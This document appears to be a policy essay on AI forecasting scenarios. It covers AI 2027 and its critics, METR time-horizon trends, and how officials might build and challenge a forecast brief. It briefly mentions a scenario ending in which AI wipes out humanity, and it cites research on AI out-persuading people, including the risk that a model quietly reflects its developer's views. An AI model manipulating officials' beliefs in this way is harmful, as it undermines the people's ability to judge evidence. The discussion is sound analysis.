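In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* tells a single story, month by month, about a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI takes over first the coding and then the research needed to build better AI. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2027. In one ending the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other people slow AI development and survive.

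Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the material in a livelier style. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", a goal that neither GO-Science nor the OECD would claim.

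The date rests partly on a quantitative model. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. They assumed no major catastrophe, no serious supply problems and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves.

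One of the two methods Jurkovic and Lifland used extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take about 1.5 months. Lifland, who allowed more for the differences between test tasks and real work, put the figure at 10 years. Both started with a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, because the step from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than the step from one day to two.

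The effect of that last assumption is easy to calculate, counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Length of task needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This adds more than two years if each doubling takes the same time, but only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release, and allowed for AI speeding up the research itself.

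Their other method estimates when AI will do about as well as the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for abilities AI would still lack, such as handling large codebases or working without constant feedback. Lifland's central guesses for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic's to about 33, and those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch to about 75. Again, they shortened the totals because AI would be helping.

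The resulting ranges were wide. After considering factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. The 2027 in the title was the single most likely year, which comes well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained this in a note added to the website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, when most readers had already seen the title. Wallis had criticised the Bank of England's fan chart for the same reason when it centred on the most likely value.

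### The critics and the revisions

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is the most thorough criticism. It points out that the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches infinity by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, all possible doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). On this curve, counting from March 2025, AI can do tasks of unlimited length by December 2028, whatever task length it started from. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

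As titotal accepts, a curve can be absurd in the long run and still be a decent approximation for two years. The more damaging complaint was that Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the 10%, one of the most important numbers in the model, without explaining it or allowing for uncertainty in it. The published range was therefore too narrow, like Report 9's range for deaths.

titotal also warned that the recent speed-up in METR's data might be temporary. On this the forecasters have done better, since GO-Science's figures imply that task lengths went on doubling about every three months until early 2026.

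Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed with parts of it. The team dropped one of its arguments that each doubling would take less time than the last, and conceded that a graph it had shared on social media did not match the model's typical path. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback, moving its median from 2027 to 2029 by one method and from 2028 to 2030 by the other.

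In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in the forecast's model. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the model should have used 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. The bug had made the median forecast about nine months too early. They added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, and the project replaced the whole model.

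AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, for a similar milestone: the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

By summer the AI Futures Project had three ways of estimating when that milestone would be reached, based on the length of tasks AI can do, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

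The speed-up method's result depends heavily on those inputs. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the milestone would come at 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 21 months. It would take 33 months if AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR found in a study, and 13 months if it made them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey.

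The AI Futures Project's earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns. The project now admits that it hadn't thought much about this and that some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. All its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them projections rather than forecasts in the terms used for epidemics. The meaning of the dates is clearer than before, but if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to say the dates were wrong.

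### Grading the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues attached dates to their claims, so people can check them. Their own organization, the AI Futures Project, checked them in 2026 and found that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario. They had expected the leading Chinese company to be about six months behind the best American models, and the gap was about seven months. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects and build up computing power by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

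The project graded its own predictions, chose the measures, and left some older predictions out of the tally, so outsiders should repeat the exercise. Even so, no one can do even this much for the UK or OECD scenarios.

Lifland also compared his own forecast with that of the 2025 model, which had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. He had distrusted the model and forecast 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Bank of England staff adjusted their models out of similar distrust.

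### Who read it

The AI 2027 team counted almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he too had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed.

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The senators heard a probability with a date, which is more than Vallance's television audience got in October 2020. But the invitation to testify doesn't show that the senators had read the story or that the story changed a decision.

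AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but the description attached to its website calls it "a detailed forecast and recommendation". *AI 2040* also says that they "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power in *AI 2027*, which they had originally introduced as one of many possible futures. Because the authors use these labels inconsistently, newspaper readers are unlikely to know which scenarios are meant as predictions.

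### The essay that hit share prices

The AI scenario with the most visible effect in 2026 was written for investors. On 22 February, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with Alap Shah and presented as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, AI agents replace so many office workers that consumer spending collapses, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

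Share prices fell on the Monday. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, named the essay as the main cause, even though its authors had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Fears about AI had been triggering share sales for a year, so the essay reached people who were ready to sell. Within days Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal.

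Slow Burn, one of the UK scenarios, also includes a market crash in 2028, which bankrupts many start-ups and slows the economy for a while. Nobody seems to have sold shares because of it. Slow Burn came out four months later and describes a milder crash, but it also gives no percentage that headlines could quote.

I can't find an equally clear case of a government changing course because of an AI scenario. 

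### Sets and stories

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), tries to combine the two forms. It contains five dated stories, each with two endings, arranged by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several develop it. Each story starts with its assumptions. In Plateau, for example, AI runs short of good data, and progress flattens further by late 2026. GO-Science's figures on task length are already evidence against that, so a reader can set Plateau aside and keep the other four.

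| Document | Horizon | Futures | Main quantities | Probabilities | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | 2030 | 5 | Position on five uncertainties | None | No new UK policy |
| GO-Science, second set | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 5 | Scores on six uncertainties | None | No new UK policy |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | 4, plus 8 variants | Scores for nine abilities, length of tasks | None | Not a main variable |
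| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superintelligence in 2027 | 1 story, 2 endings | Dates, computing power, speed of research | For the coder's arrival date, in a supplement | Part of the plot, but the timelines assume no slowdown |
| CFG | About 2029 | 5 stories, 10 endings | Dated events | None | Part of the plot |

A set of scenarios can be useful without probabilities because some decisions don't need them. If a plan to train more cybersecurity staff helps in all five UK scenarios, the government can go ahead without knowing which is most likely. Catherine Mann used the Bank of England's scenarios this way in November 2025. A set also makes it harder for people to focus on a single future, as they did with the highest of the four curves in October 2020.

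GO-Science writes that the real future will include elements of every scenario, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove the set wrong. That is acceptable for a planning exercise, but it means the scenarios can't gain trust through accurate predictions, and a busy department can ignore them without disagreeing with anything in them.

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend telling a single story by arguing that concrete detail raises questions that vague claims hide, and that it lets people judge years later who was right. Both points hold up well, but detail also makes a story less likely as a whole. If a story contains 20 events, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all 20 happen is about 12%. Yet readers tend to think a detailed story is more likely, because detail makes it easier to believe. titotal suspects that AI 2027 spread because it joined a gripping story to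 research that looked rigorous, and the Citrini essay suggests that a story can spread widely without such research.

Defenders of AI 2027 also argue that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late, so a flawed model that predicts an early date can still be useful. Greene, Mann and Pill made much the same argument for raising interest rates in July 2026. Both arguments still require a rough probability of the outcome they are meant to guard against.

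Officials who are given no probabilities may make up their own without noticing. Someone handed five scenarios could easily assume they are equally likely, which would give Take-Off a 20% chance. Kokotajlo's testimony suggests he would put it much higher. GO-Science didn't ask its own experts for probabilities, so readers of its report can't tell whether those experts would go higher or lower.

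## Presenting and challenging an AI scenario: a worked example

Officials who want to measure AI progress often start with a chart showing the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It comes from METR, the evaluator whose figures GO-Science used. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters.

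Suppose a minister hears that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours) and asks when that will happen. One official has to write the briefing, and another should try to find fault with it.

### What the chart measures

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to measure how long each one takes a person. It then fits a curve to each AI agent's results on the same tasks to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the time horizon.

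METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misunderstandings. An agent with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours, and it cannot do everything that an employee does in a day. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while the human testers know as little about the background as a new hire would. The agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

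In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It published new results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

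The rest is arithmetic:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(167 ÷ current length in hours)

If a work week is 40 hours, the agents need 2.1 more doublings. That would take a little over seven months at the recent pace, or 14 months at the seven-month doubling time in the OECD's paper. An official who trusted only the old 16-hour limit would count 3.4 doublings. Those would take 13 to 14 months if the length doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

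METR publishes its code and much of its data, so outsiders have been able to check its calculations. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. They would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range could therefore mislead anyone who extends it to longer tasks.

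Results from real work are much less impressive. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks they finished 35%, up from 13%.

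Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those four figures suggests that agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. Each month's curve rests on only two points, so the estimates are crude. Researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of task by October, but 2.2 hours is still far short of a work week.

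| Starting length | Doublings to 167 hours | Date if length doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 hours (a work week × 2.3) | 0.9 | February 2027 | May 2027 |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 16 hours (limit of METR's old tests) | 3.4 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's research tasks) | 6.2 | August 2028 | June 2030 |

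The gap between METR's test results and OpenAI's internal figures makes the date at least a year later. Both measures are valid, but METR tests what an agent can do when the task and the definition of success are clear, while OpenAI's figures include vague tasks and cases where a researcher stepped in without needing to.

### From headline to brief

The brief below gives probabilities for whether AI will do a month's work by next July. A hurried adviser would take one cell of the table and write that it will. The probabilities are illustrative, and a real team would have to argue about them.

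| Part | Text of the brief |
|---|---|
| Question | When will the best AI agent complete, in half its attempts, self-contained software and research tasks that take a skilled newcomer 167 hours? |
| Answer | Likely (55% to 75%) by the end of 2027 on tests. Unlikely (25% to 35%) by then on the everyday work of an AI company. |
| Conditions | The trend of the past year continues, and no government or company deliberately slows development. |
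| Range | February 2027 to November 2028 on tests. On everyday work, August 2028 to June 2030, or earlier if AI speeds up AI research. |
| Confidence | Low. METR has few very long tasks, and outsiders can't check companies' internal figures. |
| Date of the data | 20 November 2026 for METR, October 2026 for OpenAI. |
| Dissent | Some forecasters expect AI to replace human researchers entirely in 2027. Others think that test results greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. |
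| Signs that would confirm it | METR measures 80 hours by March 2027. Agents finish half of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks by May 2027. |
| Signs that would sink it | METR still measures less than 80 hours at the end of June 2027. |

The brief states a probability for the event and, separately, a level of confidence in the evidence. The question row spells out the event to keep readers from misreading the probability, as ministers could have misread Chris Whitty's 10%. The brief puts numbers beside "likely" and "unlikely" because people trusted a figure less after reading a vague caveat than after reading a range.

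The signs and the answer come from the same arithmetic. A horizon of 40 hours in November would reach 80 hours in March if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in late June if it doubles every seven. If it takes longer than that, even the cautious trend was too fast. Other scenario documents would be more useful if they included dates like these, because an official could check them in five minutes.

The brief also needs a heading that won't mislead on its own, because many people will read nothing else. "Month-long test tasks likely by end of 2027 if progress continues; everyday work probably later" is clumsy, but a newspaper couldn't easily turn it into the adviser's headline.

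### The official's questions

An official should first ask whether the scenario describes what will happen or what would happen under certain conditions. The dates in the table are projections, valid if the trend continues, while the probabilities in the brief are a forecast. Hallett's finding that ministers confused scenarios with forecasts is strong, because the slides, diaries and modellers' testimony all support it. Many Australians made a similar mistake about the Reserve Bank's 2024 date. But there is no good evidence that asking this question first prevents the confusion.

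The trend assumes that companies keep finding better methods and buying more computing power, and that nobody stops them. SPI-M-O's models probably missed the turn in the epidemic in the summer of 2021 because they too held behaviour constant, though nobody has proved it. The trend also fixes the success rate at 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used 80% instead, and the horizons he derived from benchmark scores were then 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

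The official should then ask who else has modelled the claim and whether they worked independently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods to estimate when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers. The methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. That milestone is harder than a month-long test task, so if these dates are right, the brief's answer is too cautious.

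But Lifland and colleagues' estimates are not independent of METR's. They name a METR report as the biggest reason for their change of mind. Nikola Jurkovic, who built the 2025 forecast behind AI 2027 with Lifland, is now a contributor to METR's November update. An official who cites both METR and the AI Futures Project therefore has perhaps one and a half independent sources. OpenAI's figures are more independent, and they point to later dates.

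The value of combining models is the best-supported finding behind these questions, because researchers scored thousands of combined epidemic forecasts against outcomes. It applies only partly to AI, where most estimates come from a few people and only a small number have been scored.

An official with little time should ask what would change the answer. If METR's starting figure, the most visible uncertainty, is too high by a factor of 2.3, the date comes only about four months later at the recent pace. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months adds another seven months, and switching from tests to everyday work adds at least a year. Similarly, in March 2020 the undercount of hospital patients mattered more than the more visible uncertainty about the doubling time, which SAGE's advisers argued about. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it comes largely from Ferguson.

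The chart also leaves out the time people spend checking the agent's work. Suppose that a person needs 20 hours to check a month of the agent's work and that half the attempts succeed. On average, a success then takes two attempts and 40 hours of checking, which saves 127 of the 167 hours the person would have needed to do the work. But if GPT-5's pattern holds for month-long tasks, the agent will fail at a third of them however often it tries. The person would spend 20 hours checking each attempt at those tasks and then have to do the work anyway. If the person can't tell a good result from a bad one without redoing the work, the agent saves no time.

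Documents from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that ministers had no estimate of the economic cost of a lockdown in March 2020. It is much harder to show that an estimate would have changed their decision. The Treasury built a model linking the epidemic and the economy that summer. Robert Harrison, who ran analysis for the government's COVID-19 taskforce, told the inquiry that he learned of the model only five years later, from the Treasury's witness statements (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025).

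Finally, the official should ask who chose the scenarios. METR chose the tasks, OpenAI chose which of its work to count, and someone in the department chose "a month" because it sounds impressive. A minister responsible for cybersecurity might learn more from asking about six-hour tasks. A set of scenarios can also leave out what happens. None of the Bank of England's three scenarios in April 2026 allowed for the economy holding up as well as it did, though this is only one example and does not show that other people would have chosen better.

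### Existing procedures for challenge

The UK government has had guidance on checking models since 2015, when the Treasury published the Aqua Book. In 2012, the government had cancelled a rail franchise competition after officials found serious errors in the Department for Transport's calculations. Under the guidance, analysts should make their work repeatable, test it against reality and state its uncertainty. Somebody who did not do the analysis should also check it, more thoroughly when more is at stake.

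According to Harrison's evidence, his team drafted a one-page paper in the autumn of 2021 that included a Treasury estimate that mandatory working from home would cost an extra £11 billion to £18 billion a year. He asked for the calculations, and the Treasury refused to provide them. He took the figure out because it came without workings, telling colleagues that it "should be struck from the record". He added that, with so much uncertainty, declining to give any number was "not a totally unreasonable" position.

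The rule kept an unchecked figure out of a paper for ministers, but only because Harrison insisted. The Treasury, which had published the rules, resisted them and asked him to label its work "internal analysis" instead of naming the department. The figure reached the press anyway, through a leak that left out "per year".

Harrison also took the Joint Intelligence Committee as an example to follow. Its analysts agree on what the evidence shows before anyone discusses what to do. He had worked in national security and was surprised to find no equivalent for domestic policy. On 27 October 2020, in his second week in the job, he asked his team for a single page of key judgements and a statement of confidence, without policy recommendations. Four days later Patrick Vallance presented the 4,000-a-day curve on television.

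The system took months to work. From November, Harrison brought departments together in regular meetings. He also told outside scientists, in confidence, what the government was trying to achieve and which options were realistic, and he recalls no significant leaks. By the time the government published its plan for leaving lockdown in February 2021, he thought the analysis was much better. He called the improvement "empirically proven", but that is too strong because he was judging his own work and had no scores to support the claim. However, Matt Keeling, a modeller with no reason to flatter him, also said that good dialogue with officials began in early 2021.

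The intelligence model can also fail. The Joint Intelligence Committee approved incorrect assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002, and Harrison explained that the separation of analysis from policy became much stricter after the Butler Report of 2004. The model's domestic counterpart, the Joint Data and Analysis Centre, which the Cabinet Office set up in 2022, is also weak. Harrison says it has about 35 staff. He had recommended 160, at a cost of £18.2 million, and wanted the unit to be independent of the policy team it now sits in.

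The brief above uses the same fixed scale of probability words as British intelligence analysts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the best evidence on intelligence forecasts. It scored about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. The study shows that analysts can attach probabilities to uncertain political questions, but it had no comparison group that worked without the fixed words, so it doesn't show that those words caused the accuracy.

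A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or a conclusion. Harrison's staff borrowed a simpler version from SPI-M, whose members presented their work by saying "Tell me why I'm wrong". *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports experiments in which people had more original thoughts after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone who was told to disagree. For the month-long task, a department would probably learn more by inviting Naam and Lifland to the same meeting than by asking a colleague to play the sceptic.

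Outsiders have a good record of checking models. titotal found the unexplained assumption in the AI 2027 model, and two critics used a screenshot to test the winter curves of October 2020. In both cases the modellers had published enough for outsiders to check their work.

### Objections

Epidemiologists could look at past flu epidemics, and the Bank of England at earlier energy shocks, but nobody has watched machines take over month-long tasks before. This is a good reason to write "low confidence", but a weaker reason to refuse to forecast, because some AI forecasts already have results. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours or so. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, when METR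 measured about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, she thought this forecast was much too low. The November figure of a 40-hour work week is right at the top of her January range.

Lifland and colleagues had more reason to be surprised. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, but METR's report on Anthropic implied that it was. AI 2027, by the same group, had predicted faster progress than occurred. The record is short and has errors in both directions, but forecasters could add to it quickly by stating each quarter what they expect METR to measure next.

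The developers hold much of the data and have an interest in the result. In an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The figures it published in November include a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, which makes the intern sound less impressive. A company gains little from publishing results like that, so they deserve more trust than the announcement.

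The evidence about Anthropic is harder to handle. METR estimated that the company is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Harrison's rule on the Treasury's billions would keep the estimate out of the brief until someone outside could see the workings. That seems slightly too strict, since METR did see the evidence and has no product to sell. A fair compromise is to report the estimate under "dissent", name who has checked it, and leave it out of the main range. This makes the brief more conservative than Lifland and colleagues, who moved their dates largely because of the estimate.

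A government could put more weight on outside tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models some of the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch judged the work by its own standard, but any department could run a similar test with its own files.

The most serious objection is that heavy hedging can excuse delay. In late February 2020 ministers could not tell from SAGE's bland minutes how worried the modellers were. A minister who reads "low confidence" and a range from 2027 to 2030 may well decide to wait.

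The answer depends partly on how the range of dates compares with the time needed to prepare. Suppose a department needs a year to train staff to check AI agents' work. If the early date is July 2027, training should have started five months ago, even though the late date is years away. Waiting for March's measurement to confirm the fast trend would leave only four months. The official can therefore recommend starting the training now and putting off anything expensive or hard to reverse until the signs arrive.

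This advice belongs in a separate options paper alongside the brief, so that nobody adjusts the probabilities to support it. Harrison admitted that separating the two takes time. In a fast crisis, that might be a reason to write both on the same day, but not to combine them.

### Scenarios written by AI systems

Departments can already ask an AI model to write the brief, and the results may be good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with ten of the best AI bots on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

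Those questions covered May to August 2026, so the answers came within months. A scenario for 2030 depends on choices the bots never had to make, such as which futures to include and which conditions to hold fixed. METR's November results give some reason to doubt that models would make such choices well. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

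AI models are also very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Officials reading a brief may be harder to persuade than the public, but vivid, detailed scenarios are easier to believe than they should be, even when a person writes them. If a model can produce 50 such scenarios in an hour, whoever chooses among them can find a persuasive one for almost any policy.

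Officials also can't treat agreement between models as independent support, because runs of one model share the same training and different companies' models are trained on much of the same text. A model may also reflect its developer's view of how fast AI will progress, and a reader couldn't easily tell.

AI would be more useful as a checker. A coding error made the AI 2027 forecast nine months too early, and models are strongest at work with checkable answers, such as finding errors in code. A department could have one model rebuild the calculation from the written assumptions and another look for conditions that the brief leaves out, then give both results to the people who must defend the brief. If a model does write a scenario, the department should keep the prompts and discarded drafts, because without them nobody could later tell who chose the scenarios.
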